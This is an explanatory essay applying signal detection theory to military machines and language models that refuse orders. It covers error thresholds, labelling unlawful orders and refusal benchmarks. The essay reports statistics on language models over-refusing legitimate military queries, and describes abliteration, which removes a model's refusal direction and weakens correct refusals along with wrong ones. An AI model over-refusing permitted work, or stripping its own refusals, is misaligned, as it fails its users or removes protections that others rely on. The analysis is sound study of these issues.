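# Signal detection theory for machine refusal of military orders: thresholds, discrimination and deferral

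## The four outcomes of an order and the theory that describes them

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence. Engineers working on radar and psychologists studying perception developed it in the early 1950s, and researchers in medicine, memory and machine learning now use it routinely. It also fits a military machine that can refuse orders, because the machine must comply or refuse based on imperfect evidence about whether an order is lawful. Since that evidence will sometimes be misleading, the machine will refuse some lawful orders and carry out some unlawful ones. The theory separates two causes of these errors, the amount of evidence needed to trigger a refusal and how well the evidence distinguishes lawful orders from unlawful ones.

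Since the order is either lawful or unlawful, and the machine either refuses or complies, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The machine refuses | The machine complies |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is unlawful** | Correct refusal ("hit") | Wrongful compliance ("miss") |
| **The order is lawful** | Wrongful refusal ("false alarm") | Correct compliance ("correct rejection") |

The names in quotation marks are the traditional ones. "Correct rejection" is awkward here because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present, so a refusing machine makes a correct rejection when it rightly carries out an order.

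It is easy to build a machine that never refuses a lawful order, by making it carry out every order, or one that never carries out an unlawful order, by making it ignore them all. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that does not respond is enough to achieve non-compliance. They also hold that a machine that always does as people ask may be unsafe. Useful machines lie somewhere between these extremes, as guide dogs do. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, offers the guide dog as a model for artificial teammates. Trainers teach the dog to stay put if its handler tells it to go forward when a car is coming, but a dog that also stayed put when the road was clear would be nearly useless, even though it would be safe.

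### A drone over My Lai

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, where faulty intelligence had placed a unit of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrilla force. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, circling overhead in a helicopter, landed several times to help the villagers and confronted Calley. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, ask what might happen if a drone were flying in Thompson's place. Their hypothetical "Thompson drone" would use computer vision to tell unarmed civilians from combatants, and would send the soldiers text or voice messages to prevent a violation of the laws of war. Probasco and Jang judged that nobody could yet build such a drone, but that it was becoming plausible.

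They sort the roles it could play by how freely people may ignore it. A "coach" gives advice that a lieutenant can disregard, though doing so may lead to a report to headquarters. An "enforcer" leaves no such freedom; Thompson came close to this role when he told his crew to shoot any soldiers who fired on him or the villagers. Refusal is a more modest power, since a drone that refuses an order only withholds its own part in what the soldiers are doing. Suppose the lieutenant orders the drone to fire on a group of people running towards a bunker. If they are villagers, the order is unlawful, and the drone's choice is between a correct refusal and a wrongful compliance. If they are fighters who have been shooting at the platoon, the order may well be lawful, and a refusal leaves the platoon without support it needs. Even a correct refusal has limited effect, because soldiers with rifles can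 go on without the drone.

The drone would have much the same evidence that Thompson had. According to the account that Probasco and Jang quote, he told Calley that the people appeared to be civilians, that the helicopter had taken no fire, and that there was no sign of combatants in the area. These observations are evidence that the people were civilians, but they aren't conclusive, because fighters can hide their weapons and a quiet bunker can hold a machine gun. A guide dog or a civilian machine has an easier task, because danger to a person is nearly sufficient reason to refuse. Slavkovik and colleagues would not let a user override a refusal that protects bystanders. In war, lawful attacks also kill people, so the harm an order will do is weak evidence that it is unlawful. The drone would need to know who the people are and what they are doing.

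A machine might also have to choose alone, because an autonomous military system may operate where communications are down and faster than a commander can intervene (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced a similar problem for decades. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named it the always/never dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, write that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never when there is no legal order. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the US Senate why planners cannot relax either requirement. If adversaries believed a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable, they would have a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis. And a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could start an escalation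 that threatens civilisation.

A measure that helps meet one demand tends to hurt the other. During the later Cold War, American weapons stationed near potential battlefields carried permissive action links, locks that left a weapon inert for anyone without the code. Such a lock serves "never", but it could defeat "always" if the code failed to arrive in wartime. Pre-delegation, in which a president authorises certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, has the opposite effect. Feaver and Geers (2017) explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that a commander who is to launch after losing all contact with the political leadership must already hold everything that a genuine launch order requires. That commander could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Feaver and Geers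 add strict civilian control as a third demand, which can make the first two even harder to reconcile. Feaver concluded that no single optimal solution exists, and that the right balance changes with technology and the strategic situation.

A machine that can refuse orders fails at "always" when it refuses a lawful order (a wrongful refusal) and at "never" when it carries out an unlawful one (a wrongful compliance). The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because much of the nuclear "never" concerns authenticity, meaning whether the order comes from the person entitled to give it. Codes can settle that question with great confidence, but no code establishes whether an order is lawful. Feaver asked the senators whether the various echelons would recognise an authenticated launch order as also legal.

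Most of the officers who would carry out an American nuclear launch order probably could not judge whether it was lawful, on the evidence of Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a history and analysis of American launch authority. Missile officers in underground bunkers have the same legal duty as their superiors to disobey an unlawful order, but they receive a launch order with almost no context. They do not know the reason for it, or whether the United States is under attack, so they have no basis for judging its legality and presume that orders from competent authority are legal. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command have access to early-warning information, and Knight-Boyle concludes that only they are in a position to refuse.

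Feaver's observation about nuclear weapons suggests that the two errors are also connected in practice. In what he calls the "paradox of control", the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point where the subordinates cannot do their jobs, the stronger the incentive to find workarounds. A platoon whose drone kept refusing lawful orders would have the same incentive, and a workaround for the wrongful refusals would also bypass the correct ones.

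### Two curves and a threshold

Radar operators faced a simpler version of the same uncertainty when they had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was a hostile aircraft or nothing. Much of the early theory came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a voltage vary over a fixed interval and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several practical cases. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) applied the approach to people trying to detect light signals against a uniformly lit background. Green and Swets (1966) built it into a general theory of perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

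Psychologists needed such a theory because they had long struggled to measure how sensitive a person is to a faint stimulus. The hit rate alone is not enough, since an observer who says "yes" every time never misses. From Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century onwards, researchers had corrected the hit rate for false alarms, but only by approximations. The new theory combined the two rates in a principled way. It also kept Fechner's idea that an error need not be a guess, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, places at the theory's root. Someone who judges an 18-gram weight to be heavier than a 20-gram one may be accurately reporting what they felt, because sensation varies at random from one trial to the next. Similarly, a machine can wrongly refuse a lawful order that happens to look bad, even when every sensor and line of software has worked as designed.

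The model assumes that the machine condenses all its evidence about an order into one number, which is higher the more unlawful the order looks. The numbers for lawful orders follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in which most values cluster around a typical one. Unlawful orders form a second bell curve centred on a higher number. The two curves overlap, so some lawful orders look worse than some unlawful ones. The machine refuses every order whose number exceeds a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion.

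Two quantities describe this arrangement. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The position of the threshold, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two centres, in the same units. At c = 0 the threshold lies exactly halfway. A lower c means more refusals and a higher c fewer. Nobody can see the curves directly, but two observable rates are enough to recover both quantities:

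d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unlawful orders that the machine refuses, and F is the share of lawful orders it refuses. The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of the centre, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

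The formulas can be derived by placing the centre of the lawful curve at 0, the centre of the unlawful curve at d′, and the threshold at t. The share of lawful orders above t is F, and because the bell curve is symmetrical, z(F) = −t. The unlawful curve has the same shape but lies d′ further to the right, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and leaves d′. Adding them, halving the sum and changing its sign gives t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint. Because d′ does not depend on t, it allows a fair comparison between two machines that run at different thresholds.

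Wixted gives an example in which accuracy is a misleading measure of discrimination. Two people take a memory test in which they sort faces they have seen before from new ones. The first calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old". The second calls 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones "old". Both have a d′ of about 2, so they tell old faces from new ones about equally well. But the second person says "old" on weaker evidence, with a c of about −1, compared with 0 for the first. This lowers the second person's average accuracy across the two kinds of face to 74%, compared with 84% for the first.

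### Ten thousand orders

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a machine receives 10,000 orders, of which 9,900 are lawful and 100 unlawful. The base rate, or share of orders that are unlawful, is therefore 1%. The evidence values for lawful orders have a mean of 0 and those for unlawful orders a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = 2. These figures are invented, and the 1% is not an estimate of how often commanders give unlawful orders.

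A threshold of 1 is halfway between the centres of the two curves. It is one standard deviation above the centre of the lawful curve, and about 15.9% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the machine wrongly refuses about 1,571 of the 9,900 lawful orders. The threshold is also one standard deviation below the centre of the unlawful curve, so about 84 of the 100 unlawful orders exceed it. The same calculation for higher thresholds gives the following counts.

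| Threshold | c | Correct refusals | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals | Correct compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 8,329 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 9,675 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 84 | 13 | 9,887 |

As the threshold in the table rises, wrongful refusals fall and wrongful compliances rise, but the trade-off is far from constant. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 prevents 1,346 wrongful refusals and adds 34 wrongful compliances, or about 39 refusals prevented for each compliance added. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds another 34 wrongful compliances but prevents only 212 wrongful refusals, about six for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the curves can't show.

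No threshold eliminates both errors. To bring the expected number of wrongful compliances below one, the threshold would have to drop to about −0.33, where the machine would refuse some 6,200 of the 9,900 lawful orders. To bring the expected number of wrongful refusals below one, it would have to rise to about 3.72, where the machine would refuse only 4 of the 100 unlawful orders. This always/never dilemma comes from the overlap between the curves, and it would remain even if every engineer and commander were perfectly competent and well-intentioned.

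### The ROC curve

A graph can show every threshold at once, with the wrongful-refusal rate F on the horizontal axis, the correct-refusal rate H on the vertical axis, and a point for each threshold. In the example, a threshold of 3 gives F of about 0.001 and H = 0.16, which is near the lower left corner. A threshold of 2 gives F = 0.02 and H = 0.50, and a threshold of 1 gives F = 0.16 and H = 0.84. The points lie on a bowed line called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, named for its origin in radio receivers. A system in service runs at one point on the curve, called its operating point. The machine that always complies is at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero, and the machine that refuses everything is at the top right, where both are one.

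Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the ROC curve, and only a change in discrimination produces a different curve. At d′ = 0 the curve is a straight diagonal on which H always equals F. Knight-Boyle's missile officers are roughly in this position when judging whether an order is lawful. If a machine with no more evidence than they have refused a tenth of the 10,000 orders, it would on average refuse 10 unlawful orders and 990 lawful ones, and no adjustment of its threshold would improve the ratio. As d′ increases, the curve bows further towards the top left corner, where a perfect machine would be. If the evidence in the example improved to d′ = 4, a threshold of 3 would yield the same 84 correct refusals as before, with 13 wrongful refusals instead of 1,571. The two distributions would still overlap, because the tails of a bell curve never end, but very few orders would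 fall in the overlap.

Some machines have no threshold to adjust. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a "deliberately non-compliant" design, which refuses any command in a predefined set, and a "predictably non-compliant" one, which disobeys when a situation breaches some priority threshold. They consider the first simple but not very robust. On the graph, a fixed list of forbidden commands is a single point. Its designers can measure its two error rates, but they must rewrite the list to trade one error for the other.

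The formulas for d′ and c assume two bell curves of equal width, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from this. Orders may well do so, because they can be unlawful in many ways, some glaring and some subtle, and this variety would probably make the curve for unlawful orders wider than the curve for lawful ones. The calculated d′ would then change as the threshold moved. The area under the ROC curve is a more robust measure because it does not assume a particular shape for either distribution. It equals the chance that the machine rates a randomly chosen unlawful order as worse than a randomly chosen lawful one. A machine with no discrimination scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and the machine in the example scores about 0.92.

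Whichever measure the machine's builders choose, they must first know which orders were in fact unlawful. In a laboratory this is easy, because the experimenter decides on each trial whether to present the light or the tone. With military orders, somebody has to apply the law to sort the 9,900 from the 100.

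## Defining the unlawful order to be detected

The correct-refusal and wrongful-refusal rates cannot be calculated until someone decides which orders are unlawful. Two teams with different definitions could report different values of d′ for the same machine and the same set of orders. Teams also need to classify the orders before the test begins, because a team that settles borderline cases after seeing what the machine refused will be tempted to match the machine's responses.

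American military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order, according to Maurer (2026) in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, treats an order to perform a military duty as lawful unless it is "patently illegal", for example because it directs someone to commit a crime. The manual does not define "patently".

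### Three candidate definitions

The narrowest definition covers only manifestly unlawful orders, which a soldier must disobey and can be prosecuted for carrying out. Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, quotes the Italian judges who dealt with the 1944 Fosse Ardeatine massacre in Rome. They held that an order is manifestly criminal if the average person immediately perceives it as criminal, based on ordinary experience, common sense and a normal sense of humanity. An order to shoot a peaceful passer-by meets this test. An Italian soldier who thinks an order only breaks regulations must say so and give reasons, but must carry it out if the superior confirms it. Lawyers disagree about orders that are criminal but not manifestly so.

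This standard works tolerably well for deciding whom to punish, but it is a poor definition of the signal. "Manifest" describes how strong the evidence of unlawfulness is, and in signal detection theory the threshold sets how strong that evidence must be. In the example of 10,000 orders, a machine with a threshold of 2 refuses 50 of the 100 unlawful ones. If ordinary people's impressions match the machine's evidence and the team counts only those 50 glaring orders as unlawful, the correct-refusal rate rises from 50% to 100%, even though the same machine still carries out the other 50.

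A second possible definition covers any order that would break the law of war. Under that law, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. This definition doesn't depend on how the order looks to an average person, but applying it takes legal skill and extensive information.

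The third candidate is a breach of the rules of engagement, the directives in which commanders set out when and how their forces may fight. These rules are written down, which makes them easier to program, and they are often stricter than the law. But they change from mission to mission, and they come from the chain of command that the machine is supposed to check. If the rules authorised torture, a machine that treated only breaches of the rules as unlawful would carry out an order to torture.

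To see how much the choice matters, suppose 20 of the 100 unlawful orders are manifestly unlawful and the other 80 break the law of war less obviously. Another 200 orders comply with the law of war but breach the rules of engagement. These figures are also invented. The machine refuses exactly the 100 orders that break the law of war.

| Orders counted as unlawful | Number | Correct refusals | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals |
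|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestly unlawful orders only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| All orders that break the law of war | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Those, plus breaches of the rules of engagement | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The machine makes no errors under the law-of-war definition. If only manifestly unlawful orders counted, 80 of its refusals would be wrongful. Adding breaches of the rules of engagement to the law-of-war definition would mean that it had carried out two-thirds of the orders it should have refused. Maurer's proposal for Congress is wider still. It would cover orders that exceed the superior's authority, violate the recipient's rights, or are not "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" for a valid military purpose. Obeying a vague but harmless order would then be a wrongful compliance.

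Armies also differ in which orders a soldier may refuse. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare two officers who believed the Iraq war was unlawful. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006, failed to persuade an American court, and left the service with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the war, and in 2005 a German court acquitted him on grounds of freedom of conscience. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that conscience may have no counterpart in a machine. But German doctrine also frees soldiers from orders that are of no use for service, and a designer could try to build that test into a machine.

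The second definition seems the best of the three for a refusing machine, because it doesn't vary with the mission or with how obvious the breach is. The 100 unlawful orders in the example are therefore orders that break the law of war. A team can still tag each test order by whether it is manifestly unlawful and whether it breaches the rules of engagement. The team can then report separately how many manifestly unlawful orders the machine missed, which commanders and courts will want to know.

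### A machine that checks orders as a lawyer would

Grimal and Pollard argue that armies may one day have a duty to use machines that can refuse orders. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a machine that catches unlawful orders is a feasible precaution, they reason, commanders will have to use it and respect its refusals. They have in mind an "embodied artificial intelligence", far more capable than present weapons, that could give and refuse orders.

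They accept that the manifest standard may be fair to soldiers, most of whom are not lawyers. Soldiers also hesitate to disobey because they fear a court martial or the contempt of their comrades. A machine could hold whole databases of law and would have no career to lose, so Grimal and Pollard would have it work as a military lawyer does. Their proposed test has five checks:

1. Is the order authentic?
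2. Is the target a legitimate military one?
3. Is the expected harm proportionate to the military advantage?
4. Has the attacker taken all practicable precautions?
5. Does the order comply with other treaties, the customs of war and national military manuals?

If an order fails any check, the machine refuses in one of three ways. It can report the problem to the order-giver and allow a similar order, reject the order but allow similar ones, or reject the order and block similar ones.

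In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire on an aircraft that the radar has identified as an enemy. The pilot's login at the start of the shift authenticates the order, and the machine confirms that the target is military. But the machine may detect a danger the pilot has missed because of bad weather or a navigational error, such as a high risk to civilians or the presence of troops on the ground whom debris might hit. It could then refuse to fire. Even if the shot were lawful, the machine might refuse because the aircraft was in a no-fly zone under the rules of engagement. Grimal and Pollard suggest that such a system aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988 might have detected the identification signal from Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the ship shot down.

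Whether the machine is right to refuse the pilot depends on the definition of an unlawful order. If the expected civilian harm is excessive, the refusal is correct under the law of war. If only the pilot's own troops are at risk, the refusal is wrongful, because the rule on excessive harm protects civilians. The no-fly-zone refusal is correct only if breaches of the rules of engagement count as unlawful. Grimal and Pollard say that under the manifest standard, a machine would allow the shot if the target was military and the harm proportionate.

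They would also have the machine reject lawful orders when it finds that the person giving them is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. Under all three definitions, refusing an order that breaks neither the law nor the rules is an error, even if the refusal is wise. A designer who wants such refusals is trying to detect mistaken orders, and would need a test set in which someone has marked them.

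Five checks in a row also give the machine five chances to refuse wrongly. If each check independently failed 2% of lawful orders, the machine would wrongly refuse nearly 10% of them, or about 950 of the 9,900. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which overrides a pilot's error, but they note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet.

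### Facts the machine may not have

Some orders, such as an order to torture a prisoner, are unlawful on their face, and a machine needs only the wording to refuse them. Others are unlawful only because of facts outside their wording. *Command responsibility* (2002), a lesson for officers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an attack on a town in which the orders list a building's location as a possible artillery target, to be shelled on a timed plan. During the advance, the troops discover that the building is a clearly marked civilian hospital. According to the lesson, a good commander cancels the fire mission at once. The order's wording is the same before and after the discovery, so a machine given only the wording could not tell that anything had changed.

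The law deals with this problem by considering what the soldier knew. According to the ICRC, a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty of a war crime only if he was aware of the circumstances that made it unlawful, or could reasonably have been expected to be. Walker-Munro (2023), in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, applies a similar rule to an Australian scenario in which an air force pilot relies on sensor data and AI assessments that have led to an unlawful order to attack. Under Australian statute, a member of the forces who obeys an unlawful order escapes conviction for a service offence if he did not know the order was unlawful and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

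Walker-Munro expects the duty to disobey to survive in a new form. He warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance, so personnel will need to understand how it reaches its recommendations and check them against other sources, such as ground, aerial or satellite surveillance. Grimal and Pollard would instead have machines check people. Both kinds of check need some independent evidence. A refusing machine that relies on the same faulty sensor data as the officer who gave the order will probably repeat the officer's mistake.

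A team building a test set can therefore label an order by the true facts or by the facts available to the machine. Labels based on the true facts measure how well the whole system protects people, and missing information lowers its d′. Labels based on the available facts measure how well the machine reasons, but a machine could score perfectly on them and still shell the hospital. Both are worth recording. At a threshold of 1, the machine in the example wrongly carries out 16 orders. If ten of these were attacks on hospitals that the machine couldn't have known about, better legal reasoning could have prevented at most six errors, and only more facts could have prevented the other ten.

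The law mixes the two approaches. Whether an attack is disproportionate depends on the harm and advantage that the attacker could expect, so an attack that kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen is not unlawful for that reason alone. To label an order correctly, a labeller must reconstruct what people could have known when they gave it and ignore how it turned out.

### What troops say they would refuse

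A survey of American troops offers a limited human comparison. *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso) reports a poll of 818 active-duty service members taken between 13 and 30 June 2025. Of these, 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. The researchers' university, UMass Amherst (2025), described the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the law even when ordered to violate it. Asked to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter wrote of orders that were "obviously" wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, which is close to the manifest standard. The most common example, given by 26%, was harming civilians.

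But when asked about particular orders, only between a third and a half said they would refuse to torture prisoners, to kill civilians by shooting or starvation, or to attack a city with a nuclear bomb. When the question about the bomb came first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of respondents who had first thought and written about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law also raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

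These figures measure what troops know about their duty and what they say they would do. They don't measure detection, because the questions described the unlawful act explicitly and troops didn't have to work out from a radio message or a blurred image whether the people in view were civilians. They also don't include a wrongful-refusal rate, since the scenarios that Carpenter and Santoso report all involve unlawful acts. The order to drop the bomb was the same whichever question came first, so the 13-point fall looks like a lower threshold for refusal. Confirming that would require testing whether the same prompting also made troops refuse lawful orders more often. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question".

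### When experts disagree about the labels

The lawyers who label a test set may reach different answers even with an agreed definition and all the facts. Proportionality is a particular problem because it requires them to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how consistently people do this. Its participants were 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. They could permit no civilian deaths, almost any number, or a maximum they specified, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

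Both expert groups understood the principle. Unlike the laypeople, they consistently allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. But their limits were far apart, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019). For the headquarters, the median limit was 125 deaths among the academics and 50 among the officers. The middle half of answers spanned 450 deaths among the academics and 183 among the officers. Suppose a commander orders a strike on the headquarters that will probably kill 100 civilians, and the machine refuses. The median officer would call this a correct refusal and the median academic a wrongful one. In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers argue that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

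Politics seems to account for some of the disagreement in a related experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether targeted killings were proportional. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that 90.9% of "hawks" called the plan proportional, compared with 78.1% of "centrists" and 52.1% of "doves". But there was no sign that changes in the facts affected hawks and doves differently. Both groups appear to have weighed the evidence in much the same way but applied different thresholds, so signal detection theory describes the people who write the labels as well as the machine.

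Wrong labels make a good machine look worse than it is. Suppose a perfect detector is tested on 1,000 lawful and 1,000 unlawful orders, and 10% of each class is mislabelled. The detector refuses every unlawful order and complies with every lawful one, but 100 of the orders it refuses are labelled lawful and 100 of those it obeys are labelled unlawful. Its correct-refusal rate therefore appears to be 90% and its wrongful-refusal rate 10%. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) about −1.28, its d′ appears to be about 2.56, when its true value is infinite.

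The same labels also make the difference between machines look smaller than it is. With the threshold at the midpoint, a machine with a true d′ of 2 would appear to have a d′ of about 1.5, and one with a true d′ of 4 would appear to have about 2.4. A team that doubled its machine's d′ from 2 to 4 would therefore measure less than half of the improvement.

Label errors distort a detector's measured performance more when unlawful orders are rare. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong in the example of 10,000 orders, 990 lawful orders are labeled unlawful, along with 90 truly unlawful ones. The perfect detector refuses those 90 and complies with the 990, so it appears to catch only about 8% of unlawful orders. Its apparent d′ falls to about 1.7.

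These calculations assume that labelling errors are random and independent of the machine's errors. Labellers probably err most on borderline orders and in directions that reflect their politics. A machine trained on their judgements may learn the same mistakes, and testing it against labels from the same people would then overstate its accuracy. Using test labels from several people with different views, none of whom labelled the training data, would reduce this risk.

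### Whether lawfulness is a yes-or-no property

Perhaps the experts disagree because there is often no right answer. Maurer writes that most problematic orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. Court rulings do little to sort them, since prosecutors tend to pursue only the easiest cases, the obvious atrocities. If he is right, dividing 10,000 orders into 9,900 lawful and 100 unlawful ones misrepresents the law, and d′ measures the distance between two groups that don't really exist.

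Courts, however, do classify an order as lawful or unlawful when a case requires it. In an American court martial for disobedience, the military judge decides this as a question of law. A machine must also either fire a missile or not. But a judge rules on very few orders, long after the event, and a test set that puts every order into one of two classes gives a disputed airstrike the same weight as the shooting of prisoners.

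Graded labels preserve more information. If seven lawyers out of ten consider an order unlawful, the team can count it as 0.7 of an unlawful order and 0.3 of a lawful one. A refusal then adds 0.7 to the correct refusals and 0.3 to the wrongful ones. But no machine can score perfectly on an order that divides the lawyers, and the 0.7 doesn't show whether they disagree about the law or the facts. The figure also depends on who sits on the panel, as the gap between hawks and doves suggests.

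Alternatively, the team can put disputed orders into a separate "contested" class and calculate d′ from the rest. This is simpler, but it overstates the machine's ability to tell lawful from unlawful orders, because the orders lawyers agree on are likely to be the easy ones. If the contested orders are those with evidence values between 0.5 and 1.5, about 24% of the 10,000, excluding them raises the measured d′ at a threshold of 1 from 2 to about 2.7, with no change in the machine. The team should therefore publish the size of the contested class and what the machine did with the orders in it.

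A contested class is probably the better choice for a machine that will enter service, because soldiers already have a way to handle contested orders without simply obeying or refusing. Australian personnel must seek clarification of an ambiguous order, and Italian soldiers must raise their objection and see whether the superior confirms the order.

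## Measuring both error rates

Once lawyers have labelled a set of orders, a team can give them to the machine and count how many of each kind it refuses. The team needs both counts, because testing only on unlawful orders would not show how well the machine distinguishes them from lawful ones. Suppose a machine refuses 84% of unlawful orders. If it also refuses 84% of lawful orders, its d′ is 0 and it does no better than chance. If it refuses 16% of lawful orders, its d′ is about 2, and if it refuses 1%, about 3.3. Among the 9,900 lawful orders in the example, these rates would mean roughly 8,300, 1,600 and 100 wrongful refusals.

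Testing only lawful orders shows how often a machine wrongly refuses, but not how often it obeys unlawful orders. A machine that refuses no lawful orders may be an excellent judge of legality, or it may carry out every order it receives.

Most published military tests contain only legitimate requests or only harmful ones. They test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly with questions instead of orders. They therefore use refusal to answer a legitimate question as a proxy for wrongful refusal, and help with a war crime as a proxy for wrongful compliance.

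### What the military tests contain

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured wrongful refusals in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models, and they consider it dangerous for a model to refuse a soldier who needs a quick answer. They asked US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 legitimate queries that were realistic and common but that a model might treat as unsafe. Across 31 public models, the rate of hard refusals, in which a model declines for safety or policy reasons, ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

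These figures don't measure whether any of the models would refuse an unlawful request. That gap matters for judging abliteration, the remedy the team tried. This technique finds the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, then removes that direction from the model. It raised the share of the veterans' queries that EdgeRunner's own 20B model answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, and lowered performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%. This is a large improvement on a test of legitimate queries, but abliteration probably also weakens the refusals that a commander would want to keep. After the change, the model refused 57% of the team's civilian calibration prompts, compared with 95% for the least altered version. Measuring how many correct refusals the model lost would require a set of unlawful military requests.

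Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, measured the other error, compliance with unlawful requests. They wrote 322 prompts that break 161 rules of customary international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that binds states through established practice. One prompt is a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. Of the eight models they tested, Mistral Large refused the fewest prompts, 88.82%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused them all. The other six refused between 93% and 99%. But the prompts are deliberately blatant. They come from the far right of the unlawful curve, beyond most thresholds, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models would treat subtler violations.

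*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military doctrine. Language models drafted the questions from texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and people checked them. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits apply. The right answer restates the rules on excessive harm and feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, and many refused none.

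| Test | Contents | Refusal rates | Error it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 legitimate queries that models were likely to refuse | 25.8% to 98.2% (public models) | Wrongful refusal |
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 prompts that break the law of war | 88.82% to 100% | Wrongful compliance |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice questions on doctrine | 0% to 1.7% | Wrongful refusal |

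### Why the wrongful-refusal rates differ so much

Differences between models cannot explain the gap between 98.2% and 1.7%, because some models were given both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries and none of the doctrine questions. DeepSeek R1 refused fewer of the veterans' queries than any other public model, but it was one of the few models that refused any doctrine questions (1.3%). The two tests therefore rank these two models in opposite order for wrongful refusal.

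The rates probably differ mainly because of how the teams chose their questions. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted queries that models were likely to refuse. Johns and colleagues screened their questions by hand to avoid violent content, so that keywords would not trigger an oversensitive filter. The format also matters, because a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to recognise a rule, whereas a model answering a soldier's open question may have to explain how to do something violent. Neither rate estimates how often a model would refuse a soldier during an ordinary day's work. Estimating that would require a random sample of the requests soldiers actually make.

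Civilian tests show the same effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the same models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in one public test set and between 15.2% and 45.2% in another.

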